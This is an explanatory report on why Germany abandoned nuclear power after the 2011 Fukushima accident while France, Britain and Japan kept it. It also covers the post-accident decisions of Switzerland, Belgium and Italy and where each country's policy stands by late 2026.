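# Why Fukushima reversed German nuclear policy but not French, British or Japanese policy

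## What did each country decide after Fukushima, and where do those decisions stand now?

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident, which began on 11 March 2011 on Japan's northeastern coast, was the worst reactor accident since Chernobyl in 1986. Within four months, Germany's parliament voted to close every German reactor by the end of 2022. France and the United Kingdom kept their reactors and went on planning new ones. Japan also kept nuclear power as its policy, although most of its reactors have not run since. Switzerland, Belgium and Italy made decisions against nuclear power too, but none of them did quite what Germany did.

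### The accident

A magnitude 9 earthquake, the largest ever recorded in Japan, struck offshore that afternoon. Three of the plant's six reactors were running, and all three shut down as designed. Reactor fuel goes on giving off heat after shutdown, however, and pumps have to keep cooling it. Less than an hour later the tsunami overran the plant's defences and knocked out the backup generators. Without power for cooling, the water in the reactors fell, the fuel melted in all three, and hydrogen explosions wrecked the tops of three reactor buildings while television audiences around the world watched. The earthquake and tsunami killed more than 18,000 people. Over 150,000 had to leave the area around the plant, and some died during the evacuation. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Impacts of the Fukushima Daiichi Accident on Nuclear Development Policies* (2017), a review by the nuclear body of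 the OECD group of industrial democracies, attributes no deaths to radiation and puts the release at 10 to 20 percent of Chernobyl's. (In 2018 Japan's government did accept that radiation had contributed to one plant worker's fatal lung cancer.)

### Seven decisions

A phase-out is a binding decision to close existing reactors by set dates and build no replacements. A reversal is a government's binding decision to abandon the nuclear policy it held on 10 March 2011, the day before the accident. A country can do one without the other, so its policy on that date matters as much as its later decision.

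| Country | Policy on 10 March 2011 | Decision after the accident | How it was made | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Phase-out law of 2002, loosened in late 2010 by an average lifetime extension of 12 years | 30 June 2011: eight reactors stay shut, the other nine close by the end of 2022 | Cabinet, then parliament | Phase-out complete since 15 April 2023 |
| Switzerland | Replace the five reactors as they reach the end of their lives | 25 May 2011: no replacements. 21 May 2017: legal ban on new plants | Cabinet, parliament, then referendum | Four reactors running; ban in force until at least the referendum of 28 February 2027 |
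| Belgium | Phase-out law of 2003; the government had announced an extension for three reactors but not enacted it | Phase-out kept. July 2012: ten more years for one reactor | Cabinet, then parliament | Phase-out repealed on 15 May 2025; two reactors remain |
| Italy | No reactors; legislation preparing a return to nuclear power | 12–13 June 2011: legislation struck down | Referendum | Parliament passed a new enabling law on 23 September 2026; no plant has approval |
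| France | About 75 percent of electricity from nuclear power, with longer lifetimes planned | No change in 2011. July 2015: cap on capacity, and a 50 percent share by 2025 | Parliament | Cap and target repealed in 2023; six new reactors planned |
| United Kingdom | New plants to replace old ones | July 2011: eight sites confirmed for new plants | Cabinet, then parliament | Two large plants under construction |
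| Japan | Raise nuclear power to about half of electricity by 2030 | April 2014: nuclear power stays. 2015: a share of 20–22 percent by 2030 | Cabinet | Share of about 20 percent planned for 2040; 15 reactors restarted |

Germany is the only one of the seven that meets both definitions. In October 2010 its parliament voted for a lifetime extension, which let reactors run past their earlier legal limit by eight years if they had started up by 1980 and by fourteen if they were newer. The change became law in December. The accident happened three months later, and the government shut the seven oldest reactors for a three-month moratorium while it reviewed their safety. On 30 May 2011 the cabinet agreed that those seven and an eighth, Krümmel, which was already offline, would never reopen, and that the remaining nine would close in steps between 2015 and 2022. The Bundestag, the lower house,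 passed this on 30 June by 513 votes to 79.

In 2011 the German cabinet reversed its own policy, adopted only months earlier, of delaying the last reactor closure until the 2030s. It closed eight reactors at once and wrote fixed closing dates into law. The utilities sued, and in 2021 the state agreed to pay four of them about 2.4 billion euros. The Nuclear Energy Agency counts Germany among the countries that merely accelerated an existing phase-out, and calls the effect "only an issue of timing" because no German government had been planning new reactors. That is a fair description of where Germany ended up, since the 2011 law set nearly the same final date as the 2002 law, which had given each reactor an allowance of electricity worth about 32 years of operation and so pointed to a last closure in the early 2020s.

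Belgium already had a phase-out policy before the accident. Its 2003 law limited each of its seven reactors to 40 years and barred new ones. In 2009 the government announced ten extra years for the three oldest, but parliament never amended the law. After the accident the government put the extension on hold, so the phase-out remained in force. In practice Belgium then softened it, giving the Tihange 1 reactor ten extra years in July 2012. After unexpected shutdowns had taken out more than half of the country's nuclear capacity, the government extended Doel 1 and 2 as well. By the end of 2015, all three reactors had received the ten extra years announced in 2009.

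Switzerland, by contrast, reversed its policy without fully phasing out nuclear power. Utilities had applied in 2008 to build three replacement reactors. The government suspended the applications three days after the accident and cancelled them later in 2011, proposing that existing plants close after 50 years. Only the cancellation lasted. In November 2016 voters rejected a Green Party initiative to close every reactor after 45 years, by 54.2 percent to 45.8 percent on a turnout of about 45 percent. In May 2017 they approved a new energy law by 58.2 percent, on a turnout of between 42 and 43 percent. That law bans new plants but lets existing reactors run for as long as they meet safety standards (Federalna, *Švicarski parlament podržao ukidanje zabrane izgradnje novih nuklearnih elektrana*, 2026). Because it sets no closing dates, the Swiss decision is not a phase-out in the strict sense,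 although news reports routinely call it one.

Italy had no nuclear plants left to close when the Fukushima accident happened. It had given up its four reactors after a 1987 referendum held in the aftermath of Chernobyl. The centre-right government elected in 2008 wanted to start again and planned to begin building the first new plants by 2013. It suspended the plan after Fukushima, and voters ended it in June 2011 by repealing the legislation behind it. About 94 percent voted for repeal, and turnout was about 55 percent, above the 50 percent needed to make the result binding.

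After the accident, France and Britain reviewed nuclear safety and kept their existing policies. Four years later, France capped its nuclear capacity at the existing 63.2 gigawatts, a decision that came out of a wider debate about energy.

### Japan, where policy and output came apart

These decisions concern policy, meaning what a country's laws and plans provide for, and policy did not always match how much electricity the reactors produced. In 2014, Germany still got about 16 percent of its electricity from nuclear power, even though it had committed to phasing it out. Japan had just reaffirmed nuclear power as an important source of supply but got no electricity from it that year.

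Before the accident, Japan had 54 reactors supplying just under 30 percent of its electricity. Operators took them offline one after another for routine maintenance and could not start them again. Two reactors at the Ohi plant ran until September 2013, and then Japan had no nuclear output for almost two years. Utilities burned imported fossil fuel instead. Electricity prices rose by about 20 percent for households and about 30 percent for industry.

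Japan's policy changed far less. The government in office at the time of the accident drew up a plan in September 2012 to end nuclear power completely, but the cabinet did not adopt it as binding policy, and the party lost power in an election that December. The next government's energy plan, of April 2014, kept nuclear power on condition that the plants were safe. In 2015 the government set a target for nuclear power to supply 20 to 22 percent of electricity in 2030. That is less than half the 2010 plan's target, so Japan gave up its planned expansion of nuclear power but not nuclear power itself.

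To restart, a Japanese reactor must satisfy a regulator founded in 2012 and obtain local government consent. A court can still stop it afterwards, as a district court did with two reactors at Takahama in 2016. Restarts have taken much longer than forecast. The Nuclear Energy Agency cites a Japanese energy institute's estimate that 18 reactors could be back by the end of 2017, but in late 2026 only 15 of the 33 operable reactors have restarted. The latest belongs to Tokyo Electric Power, which ran Fukushima Daiichi. In *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws*, Yamaguchi (2026) reported in June that this unit, at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, was operating again, and drew attention to the gaps in Japan's plans for radioactive waste.

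The Japanese government's nuclear plans have meanwhile become more ambitious. The energy plan that the cabinet approved in February 2025 sets a nuclear share of about 20 percent of electricity for 2040 and drops an earlier promise to reduce dependence on nuclear power as far as possible. In June 2026 the economy ministry presented a draft target of replacing two to five ageing reactors by the 2040s, which News On Japan's *Japan to Replace Up to Five Nuclear Reactors by 2040s* describes as the first numerical goal for nuclear development since the accident. Nuclear power supplied 8.5 percent of electricity in fiscal year 2023, far below the 2040 target. *Reactor Restart Rekindling Japan's Nuclear Renaissance* (Proctor, 2026) reports that work on restarting the rest of the fleet was continuing in September 2026.

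### How unusual was Germany?

Four of the seven countries decided against nuclear power, which makes that response look common, but the seven are not a random sample. The thirty countries and territories that had working power reactors in March 2011 give a better base rate. The Nuclear Energy Agency reviewed their policies region by region about six years after the accident. It did not add up the results, but they can be counted from its country entries.

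| Position by early 2017 | Number | Countries and territories |
|---|---|---|
| Exit: let the fleet close without replacement | 4 | Belgium, Germany, Switzerland, Taiwan |
| Reduction: keep nuclear power, with a cap or a lower planned share | 3 | France, Japan, South Korea |
| Continuation: operate as before, build more, or both | 23 | Argentina, Armenia, Brazil, Bulgaria, Canada, China, Czech Republic, Finland, Hungary, India, Mexico, Netherlands, Pakistan, Romania, Russia, Slovakia, Slovenia, South Africa, Spain, Sweden, Ukraine, United Kingdom, United States |

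On this count, about 13 percent of nuclear countries chose to exit nuclear power, 10 percent to reduce it and 77 percent to continue. Some of these classifications are judgement calls. South Korea cut its planned nuclear share from 40 to 29 percent of generating capacity but intended to finish every reactor on its list. China lowered its 2020 goal from 80 to 58 gigawatts, which might count as a reduction, but its capacity more than doubled between 2012 and 2015. Sweden's government stopped planning for replacement reactors in 2014, but a parliamentary agreement allowed them again in 2016.

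Belgium and Germany already had phase-out laws before the accident. Of the 28 others, only Switzerland and Taiwan moved to exit. Taiwan is arguably the closest parallel to Germany, since it announced in November 2011 that its six reactors would close at the age of 40 and shut the last of them in May 2025. But Taiwan let its reactors reach that age, and only Germany ordered working reactors to close for good within months of the accident.

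Countries that were only considering nuclear power reacted more nervously, at least at first. Kuwait abandoned a plan for four reactors, and Thailand and Bahrain postponed theirs, but the United Arab Emirates began building its first plant in 2012. Worldwide, the low forecast for nuclear capacity in 2035 fell by about a quarter between the 2011 and 2014 editions of the standard projections, and the high forecast fell by 9 percent. The Nuclear Energy Agency hesitates to blame Fukushima for much of this, pointing to cheap gas, weak demand and the financial crisis. Its view deserves some caution because it exists partly to help its members develop nuclear energy. The count is based on decisions that governments announced publicly, so it does not depend on the agency's view.

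The grouping also reflects countries' positions at only one point in time. South Korea would have moved into the exit group a few months later, because the president it elected in May 2017 set about phasing out nuclear power, as the industry consultant Jeremy Gordon recounted in a column ten years after the accident. The next president, elected in 2022, reversed that policy, which would have taken the country out of the group again.

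### What governments have undone since

In the same column, Gordon judged that Switzerland "remains steadfast" on its phase-out. About five years later, in June 2026, parliament backed a government proposal to lift the ban on new plants, as Swissinfo's *Swiss parliament reopens door to nuclear power* (2026) reported. Opponents needed 50,000 signatures to force a referendum on the new law and submitted more than 131,800, according to Le News' *Swiss parties submit referendum to preserve ban on new nuclear power plants* (2026). The vote is on 28 February 2027. Swissinfo's *Switzerland to vote on nuclear power, foie gras and naturalisation* lists the right-wing People's Party, the Radical-Liberals and business representatives as supporters of lifting the ban, and the Greens, Social Democrats, Liberal Greens and some members of the Centre Party as opponents.

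On 15 May 2025, Belgium's parliament voted by 102 to 8, with 31 abstentions, to repeal both parts of the 2003 law, the reactor closing dates and the ban on new construction. The repeal came too late for five of the country's seven reactors, which had closed by the end of 2025. The other two, Doel 4 and Tihange 3, have permission to run until 2035.

Italy's parliament has reopened the way to nuclear power, which voters rejected in 2011. The lower house approved an enabling law on 4 June 2026 by 155 votes to 86, and the Senate followed on 23 September by 81 to 51. The law gives the government 12 months from its entry into force to write rules on reactor types, siting, licensing and waste. It does not itself authorise a plant or choose a site, as Pagella Politica's *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026) explains. The government hoped to have its decrees ready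 by December, according to il Giornale's *Via libera alle nuove centrali* (2026), and the energy minister has named 2033 or 2034 as a possible start for the first plants. Italians have already voted against nuclear power twice, and Euronews' *Italia, ok definitivo al nucleare* (2026) treats another referendum as an open question.

France first postponed its 50 percent target from 2025 to 2035 and then, in June 2023, abolished it together with the capacity cap. In the meantime it closed only the two reactors at Fessenheim, in 2020. Britain had set no such limits. Its government approved the Hinkley Point C plant in 2016 and committed public money to a second plant, Sizewell C, in July 2025.

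Germany's last three reactors were due to close at the end of 2022, but after Russia's invasion of Ukraine cut gas supplies, parliament let them run until 15 April 2023. The exit is still disputed. Friedrich Merz, who became chancellor in May 2025, has called it a serious strategic mistake, and in November 2026 an expert council at the think tank R21 urged a stronger role for nuclear power, as Euronews' *Kernenergie als Lösung* (2026) reported. Germany cannot keep reactors running by changing a law, as Belgium could with two of its own, because none are still in operation and operators have been dismantling the old ones.

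## Why did Germany reverse when Japan, where the accident happened, did not?

By March 2011, German opponents of nuclear power had held seats in parliament for 28 years and had passed one phase-out law. Japan had local protest movements but no national anti-nuclear party of similar weight. After the accident, the heads of both governments turned against nuclear power. Chancellor Angela Merkel's party followed her, but most of Prime Minister Naoto Kan's party did not follow him.

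### How the German opposition gained power

Germany's nuclear programme began in the 1950s with the support of all the large parties. Resistance started where utilities wanted to build reactors. *The Rise and Fall of Nuclear Energy Use in Germany* (Winter, 2013) describes how protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, on the upper Rhine, for nine months in 1975, and how about 50,000 people demonstrated at Brokdorf, near Hamburg, in 1981. The Brokdorf reactor was still built. The Wyhl reactor was not, because the state government refused to issue further licences while the protests continued, even though the courts upheld the first one.

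Police used force against some of these demonstrations, and many Germans began to ask who had the right to decide on energy policy. Schreurs (2014), in *The Ethics of Nuclear Energy*, sees this as one of the origins of the Green Party, which entered the federal parliament in 1983. A year later the Greens introduced a bill to close every nuclear installation immediately, but it failed. The Social Democrats, the country's second-largest party, had been split over nuclear power, but the Chernobyl accident of 1986 led them to decide at their 1987 conference to end its use.

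German authorities approved no new nuclear plants after Chernobyl. The federal government, which still supported the technology, made a new environment ministry responsible for nuclear safety so that the economics ministry would not both promote and supervise the industry. By then, opponents of nuclear power held public office as well as organising demonstrations. States run by Social Democrats, in some cases with the Greens, slowed licensing by demanding very extensive documentation.

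The Social Democrats and Greens formed a national government in 1998, negotiated a nuclear phase-out with the four largest utilities in 2000, and made it law in 2002. The Christian Democrats and the Free Democrats, a smaller pro-business party, never accepted it. They took office together in 2009, called nuclear power a bridge to renewable energy, and in October 2010 voted to extend the reactors' lives. Hundreds of thousands of people protested. *Climate policies after Fukushima* (Skea, Lechtenböhmer and Asuka, 2013) cites a poll for the environment ministry in which 63 percent opposed the extension and 25 percent supported it.

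### From the moratorium to the vote

In the first days after the accident, Merkel still defended nuclear power as a bridging technology. On 14 March 2011, three days after the earthquake, she suspended the extension. She argued that experts had thought such an accident practically impossible, and that if it could happen in a country as advanced as Japan, Germany could not carry on as before.

Baden-Württemberg, a large and prosperous state in the southwest, voted on 27 March. The Christian Democrats lost power there after 58 years, and the Greens led the new government. Nuclear power contributed to the result, as did anger about Stuttgart 21, an expensive railway station project.

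Merkel had meanwhile asked the existing Reactor Safety Commission to review the plants and a new ethics commission to consider whether Germany should use nuclear power at all. The ethics commission concluded that less risky alternatives were available and that the country should give up nuclear power within a decade. Coalition leaders agreed on closing dates on 30 May, the cabinet adopted the bill on 6 June and parliament passed it on 30 June. Most Christian Democrats and Free Democrats voted for it, reversing the extension of reactor lifetimes they had passed eight months earlier.

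### Did Fukushima only restore the earlier phase-out?

The extension's eight extra years for each of seven older reactors and fourteen for each of ten newer ones add up as follows:

7 × 8 + 10 × 14 = 56 + 140 = 196 reactor-years.

Skea and colleagues put the time left under the 2002 law at 67 reactor-years. With the 196 added since, German law allowed the 17 reactors a total of 263 more reactor-years of operation on the day before the accident. The 2011 law took back the 196, about three quarters of the total.

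Skea and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the decision "more or less" returned Germany to its earlier phase-out, and Winter describes it under the heading "Back to 2002 and Final Exit". This is true of the final closing date but leaves out the 196 reactor-years that the government took back.

Fukushima led the Christian Democrats to support a nuclear phase-out, which 25 years of opposition to nuclear power had not done. The extension had been law for only three months, was unpopular, and might well not have survived the next change of government, even without the accident. But the 2002 phase-out law had always depended on who was in power, and the utilities could hope to outlast it. After June 2011 all the major parties supported the phase-out, so waiting for a friendlier government no longer made sense.

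### One defector and many followers

Why did so many of the extension's supporters change position together? *Why do junctures become critical?* (Rinscheid, Eberlein and colleagues, 2020) compared the nuclear debates in Germany, Japan and Canada using discourse network analysis. Rinscheid's dissertation, *Behavioral and Institutionalist Perspectives on Preference Formation in a Contested Political Context* (2019), includes a version of the study and its coding manual. Coders read newspaper articles and noted each time a named person or organisation supported or rejected a claim about nuclear power. Software then linked the actors who made the same claims. The 558 articles yielded 1,956 statements: 1,203 from Germany's *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, 566 from *The Japan News* and 187 from Canada's *Globe and Mail*.

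One explanation is that the countries had different political coalitions before the accident. Each had an incumbent coalition of parties, ministries, firms and experts that defended the existing policy, but only Germany also had a strong challenger coalition organised against it. An accident can lead a central member of the incumbent coalition to defect. Whether others follow depends on how well connected the defector is and whether a credible alternative policy already exists. Once enough members have defected, the rest tend to copy them without reconsidering the policy themselves. This process is called a joint belief shift.

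Merkel fits the description of a defector well. She had backed the extension reluctantly and was one of the few incumbents who already agreed with some of the challengers' claims. Within three days of her announcement, many former supporters of nuclear power had voiced doubts in the press. She also weakened the remaining defenders of nuclear power in her own camp by passing the question to an ethics commission.

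To compare the countries, Rinscheid and his co-authors ranked individuals by how closely their claims connected them to everyone else in the debate. They then checked whether each of the top ten had said that Fukushima changed the conditions for nuclear power.

| | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| People ranked | Members of the incumbent coalition only | Everyone in the debate |
| Period | 12 March to 8 April 2011 | 12 March to 31 August 2011 |
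| Statements | 456 | 203 |
| The top ten | Ten politicians from the governing parties | Seven politicians, two utility executives, one safety official |
| Said that conditions had changed | 10 | 1 (Kan) |

The gap is very wide, but the two lists differ in who they include. Politicians whose chancellor has just changed the policy have a strong reason to repeat what she said, whereas utility executives do not. The German result might have been less uniform if the list had included power companies.

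The claim that Fukushima changed conditions for nuclear power is also ambiguous. Ontario Power Generation, which runs most of Canada's reactors, accepted it but meant only that the industry would face stricter safety standards. The heads of two German utilities, RWE and E.ON, called the accident a turning point but still argued for the benefits of nuclear power.

The study relies on one newspaper per country, and the Japanese one is the English edition of the *Yomiuri Shimbun*. One person coded the German articles, although a second researcher checked about 40 percent of the codes. Because only one of the three countries reversed its policy, the study can show that the sequence happened in Germany but not that every reversal needs it.

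Still, the main alternative explanations fit the two cases less well. If the governing party's ideology had decided the matter, Japan should have reversed, not Germany. Japan had a reformist government that had recently ended decades of nearly unbroken conservative rule, while Germany had a conservative government that had just extended its reactors' lives. Physical harm from the accident would also have made Japan the more likely country to reverse.

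### Why did Merkel change course?

Rinscheid and colleagues use "beliefs" to cover what people say in public about nuclear policy, sincerely or not, and what they expect others to support. They accept that Merkel may have been reassessing the risk of losing elections rather than the risk of reactors.

In *Agency and Leadership in the Post-Fukushima Nuclear Energy Discourse in Germany*, Haunss and Nullmeier argue that only the intense public debate can explain Germany's reversal. They treat the two policy changes as close to an experiment, because the same government extended the reactors' lives and then withdrew the extension while the economy, the institutions and the interests involved stayed the same. In related work with a third author, they found that supporters of the phase-out held central positions in the debate and quickly put together a coherent set of demands, which the defenders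 of nuclear power failed to do.

The argument is weakest in its claim that interests stayed the same. Seven German states held elections in 2011. The Christian Democrats could tolerate having an unpopular nuclear policy in February, but by mid-March it was a serious electoral danger to them.

*Germany's Energy and Climate Policy as an Ecology of Games* (Schneider 2025) bases its explanation on that danger. Schneider, who co-wrote the three-country study, now doubts that the leading politicians changed their minds. He thinks they were competing with the Greens, whose best issue had just become the most important one in the country, and wanted to take it off the agenda. In her memoir, Merkel mentions the coming state elections and a 45-kilometre human chain between Stuttgart and a nuclear plant. Markus Söder, then Bavaria's environment minister and an early advocate of the moratorium, has since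 gone back to supporting nuclear power. In the 2013 federal election the Christian Democrats and their Bavarian sister party had their best result since 1990, and the Greens fell behind the Left Party.

None of this proves what Merkel was thinking in March 2011. A good result two years later does not show that she planned for it, and by then the euro crisis had pushed energy down the agenda. Schneider also surveyed 48 organisations and found that 36 supported the energy transition, but the interviews ran from August 2011 to October 2012, after the decision. They show how broad the support had become but cannot explain why the government acted. Merkel announced the moratorium 13 days before the Baden-Württemberg election, so she may have feared defeat, but the defeat itself could have influenced only the permanent closures.

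Electoral fear seems to me-too politicians like Söder a sufficient motive, and for Merkel it was probably at least part of the story.

Either way, without a rival like the Greens, there would have been no such fear, and the chancellor could have waited for the news coverage to fade.

### Why Kan could not do the same

Japan's ministries, utilities and reactor manufacturers had worked together so closely since the 1950s that critics call them the "nuclear village". The economy ministry both promoted nuclear power and supervised its safety, an arrangement that Germany had avoided after Chernobyl. *Comparing electricity transitions*, by Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues, cites research showing that protest prevented the siting of more than half of Japan's planned reactors. But these local victories did not produce a national party that could threaten the government.

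Kan had supported nuclear power before the accident. On 13 July 2011 he said that Japan should gradually reduce its dependence on it and aim to do without it. His economy minister, Banri Kaieda, wanted better safety and a continued major role for nuclear power. By the measure in Rinscheid's study, Kaieda was the most central figure in the debate. Kan lost his links to the ministries and companies without gaining a strong coalition against nuclear power, and the opposition Liberal Democrats, who had governed for most of the post-war period, worked to remove him from office. He got a law supporting renewable energy through parliament in August, then resigned before he could establish a phase-out.

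His successor, Yoshihiko Noda, came closer. In June 2012 the government offered the public three options for nuclear power's share of electricity in 2030: zero, 15 percent, or 20 to 25 percent. Nearly half of the respondents in a government poll that August chose zero. On 14 September a ministerial council announced a plan to close reactors after 40 years, build no more and reach zero in the 2030s. Japan's largest business associations lobbied against any binding commitment, and Noda shelved the plan. Skea and colleagues, writing at about this time, still counted Japan alongside Germany as a country that had decided on a phase-out, but warned that the plan lacked full cabinet approval and might not survive an election.

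The Liberal Democrats won Japan's December 2012 election with a pro-nuclear programme, even though opposition to nuclear power was widespread there too. This is some of the best evidence that electoral pressure explains Germany's reversal.

### How Japan's reactors stayed shut

The Noda government did make one lasting change. In September 2012 it moved safety regulation from the economy ministry to a new agency. This mattered a great deal because the agency's new standards of July 2013 applied to existing reactors as well as new ones. Every owner had to upgrade its plants and apply for approval before restarting them. Rinscheid et al. call the reform minor, but their data end in December 2012, before the new standards.

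By custom rather than law, a restart also needs the consent of both the host town and the prefecture. At Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the regulator cleared two reactors in December 2017, later banned the plant from operating because of security failures, and lifted the ban more than two years later, in December 2023. The governor of Niigata did not consent until November 2025. Residents can also go to court. A district court stopped two Takahama reactors in 2016, and they could not run again until a higher court allowed it a year later.

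Each of these checks applies to particular reactors. A governor can withhold consent for a plant and a judge can stop it from running, but neither can change the national energy plan, which the cabinet controls. The Liberal Democrats could therefore keep nuclear power as policy for years while nuclear plants supplied hardly any electricity.

### Did energy needs decide it?

Cherp and colleagues doubt that public opposition explains the difference, since anti-nuclear feeling was strong in both countries. They look instead at electricity demand, fuel and industry from the 1970s onwards. Jessica Jewell, a co-author, dates the split to the early 1990s. Japan had fast-growing electricity demand and almost no fuel of its own, so it kept building reactors. Germany had flat demand and plenty of coal. Wind power also spread to Germany from Denmark, and by the early 2000s the wind industry employed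 more people than the nuclear industry while producing less than a tenth as much electricity. German reactor builders had gone 15 years without a domestic order.

This explains much about the 2002 law. The Social Democrats represented the coal industry, which had around 70,000 mining jobs against about 1,000 in Japan, and the Greens represented wind power, so neither party needed nuclear power. The public also came to expect less of it. In polls that Skea and colleagues cite, 60 percent of Germans in 1991 thought nuclear power would be a major energy source in 30 years, but only 26 percent thought so by 2004.

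But the account cannot explain the timing. Germany had the same coal and wind turbines, and much the same demand, in October 2010, when parliament extended the reactors' lives, as in June 2011, when it voted to close them. The Greens entered parliament seven years before the 1990 law that set off the growth of wind power, so they cannot have begun as the wind industry's lobby. Energy needs are better understood as one reason the German opposition had become so strong, and why a Japanese government that wanted to give up nuclear power had more to lose.

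## Why did France and Britain carry on while Switzerland, Belgium and Italy turned away?

In early 2011 Britain and Switzerland both had ageing reactors and planned to replace them, but neither had started building. Switzerland gave up its plans while Britain kept its own, even though Switzerland had more to lose, since it got about 38 percent of its electricity from nuclear power and Britain about 16 percent. France's decision to carry on seems easier to explain because reactors supplied three quarters of its electricity, but its parliament later voted to cut the nuclear share by a third.

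### A French consensus

France began building reactors in large numbers after the oil crisis of 1973. By 2011 it had 58, all owned by EDF, a utility in which the state held about 85 percent of the shares. A French government that closed reactors early would therefore have been writing off its own property. Brouard, Gougou and colleagues (2013), in *A Campaign Effect*, cite an official audit that put investment in the sector since 1945 at 188 billion euros.

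In the late 1970s, French protests against nuclear power were at least as large as West German ones, but almost no French party took up the cause. Brouard and colleagues scored the main parties' programmes since 1958 on a scale from 0 (no nuclear power) to 10 (ambitious expansion). Until 1988, every party was clearly in favour except the Socialists in 1981. François Mitterrand, the Socialist who won the presidency that year, cancelled one planned plant, at Plogoff in Brittany, and let the rest of the nuclear programme continue. The Socialists depended on the Communists, who firmly supported nuclear power. No anti-nuclear party won more than 3 percent in a parliamentary election until 1993.

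Public opinion mattered little under these conditions. After the Chernobyl accident, French support for nuclear power fell by 19 points, to around 40 percent in 1990, but policy hardly changed. Brouard and Guinaudeau (2014) conclude in *Policy beyond politics?* that French opinion affects nuclear policy only when the parties have an incentive to fight over the issue.

After Fukushima, the French government ordered a safety audit of all 58 reactors, Dialogue Earth reported. In *The Shelf Life of a Socio-Technical Disaster*, Hoffman and Durlak (2016) studied the official reports that followed in France, the United States and Germany. The French reports attributed the accident mainly to "extreme natural hazards" beyond what the Japanese plant was designed for. They recommended a "hardened safety core", which is extra protection for the equipment that must keep working when everything else has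 failed. The state's technical institute admitted that it could not judge with enough confidence how well each plant would survive an earthquake, but it treated this as a reason to add protection rather than close plants. Protests drew between 1,000 and 5,000 people each, and the mainstream press largely ignored them.

Hoffman and Durlak argue that this technical language made the accident seem remote from France. It probably did, but it is hard to see as an independent cause. Engineers assessing reactor safety will write about engineering, as Germany's Reactor Safety Commission also did. But the German chancellor also put the question to an ethics commission, which no French leader had a political reason to do. Hoffman and Durlak also suggest that Germany's long historical ties with Japan made the accident feel closer, but this does not explain why Switzerland, which had no such ties, turned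 away from nuclear power too.

### The 50 percent target

The accident did enter French party politics through the 2012 presidential election. In the Socialist primaries of autumn 2011, Martine Aubry wanted to phase out nuclear power, while François Hollande wanted only to reduce the country's reliance on it. Hollande won, and the Socialists then negotiated an electoral pact with the Greens, who wanted a complete exit within 20 years. In the November 2011 pact, the two parties agreed to cut the nuclear share of electricity from 75 to 50 percent by 2025 and to close 24 reactors. The Socialists also left around 60 constituencies to Green candidates.

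President Nicolas Sarkozy and the industry attacked the pact at once, and the head of EDF warned that a phase-out would put a million jobs at risk. *Le Monde* published 102 articles on nuclear energy that month, not far short of the 131 in March. The attack seems to have worked. In the surveys that Brouard and colleagues analysed, support for nuclear power rose from 50 percent in October 2011 to 58 percent in December and 66 percent in May 2012, whereas it had fallen after Chernobyl.

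Hollande won the presidency anyway, after distancing himself from the 24 closures and promising to shut only the Fessenheim plant during his term. The 50 percent target became law in 2015. Hoffman and Durlak note that the government presented it as a way to diversify the energy supply, and that fear of a Fukushima-like accident did not seem to be a direct motive. They are right about the law itself, but Fukushima still had a weak, indirect effect in France. The accident had made nuclear power an election issue for the first time since the Fifth Republic began in 1958, which gave the Greens a better bargaining position than their vote justified (their presidential candidate won 2.3 percent).

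The law named no reactors for closure. In 2017, under President Emmanuel Macron, the environment minister conceded that France could not meet the 2025 deadline without burning more fossil fuel or risking shortages, and parliament later postponed it. By then the Socialists had lost power and the pact no longer bound anyone. Public support for nuclear power also recovered. According to *Ambivalence on Nuclear Energy*, the recovery followed the elections of 2021 and 2022 and began before Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The 2023 repeal began in the Senate, which added it to a bill meant to speed up reactor construction.

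### Britain had no one to lead a reversal

Britain's Labour government called new nuclear plants economically unattractive in 2003, but by January 2008 it was inviting companies to build them. Most of the existing reactors were due to close by the early 2020s, North Sea gas was running down, and the Climate Change Act of 2008 committed the country to deep cuts in emissions. The Conservatives also supported new plants, provided they received no public subsidy. The Liberal Democrats opposed them. When they joined the Conservatives in government in May 2010, however, they agreed that their members of parliament could speak against new plants but must abstain in any vote.

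The Liberal Democrats, the one sizeable English party that opposed nuclear power, had given up their means of stopping it ten months before the accident. The energy secretary, Chris Huhne, was a Liberal Democrat and a former critic of nuclear power. He responded to the accident by asking Mike Weightman, the chief nuclear inspector, for a report. In his interim findings, in May 2011, Weightman saw no reason to restrict the operation of British plants or to change the plans for new sites. Parliament approved the eight sites in July. In his final report, in October, Weightman made 38 recommendations for improving safety and came to the same overall view.

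Officials and companies had meanwhile worked out a joint public relations strategy to limit the damage to nuclear power's reputation, according to a *Guardian* investigation cited in *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident* (Latré, Perko and Thijssen, 2017). The strategy probably made little difference, because there was little organised opposition. The Greens had one of the 650 seats in the House of Commons. Environmentalists disagreed about nuclear power, and ten days after the accident the columnist George Monbiot announced that Fukushima had turned him into a supporter.

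In Scotland, by contrast, the governing party opposed new nuclear plants. The Scottish National Party, in office since 2007, could block them by refusing planning permission. All eight approved sites were in England and Wales.

### Three countries with less to give up

Switzerland had a strong challenger coalition that could force a national referendum on any new reactor, so the industry needed a majority of voters as well as of parliament. Protesters had occupied the site of a planned reactor at Kaiseraugst, near Basel, in 1975, and the utilities eventually abandoned the project. In 1990 voters approved a ten-year ban on new plants. Voter support was uncertain even before the accident. In February 2011 the canton of Bern backed a replacement for the Mühleberg reactor by only 51.2 percent in a consultative vote. After Fukushima, and with a federal election due in October, the centrist Christian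 Democrats and a small conservative party dropped their support for new plants, which gave them a majority together with the Social Democrats and Greens. The utilities lost three applications for new plants, none of which had been licensed.

Belgium had made its decision much earlier. A moratorium in 1988 stopped the construction of a fifth reactor at Doel, as Franchino recounts, and the Flemish and French-speaking Greens obtained the phase-out law of 2003 in coalition with Liberals and Socialists. They did badly in that year's election and left the government, but the law stayed in force. Keeping it after Fukushima required no new majority, whereas the promised extension for the three oldest reactors did. From 2010 until December 2011 the country had only a caretaker government, which could hardly push a contested change through parliament. Belgium had no plants on order either. It stood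 to lose ten years of output from three reactors with just under a third of its nuclear capacity, and later governments granted those years after all.

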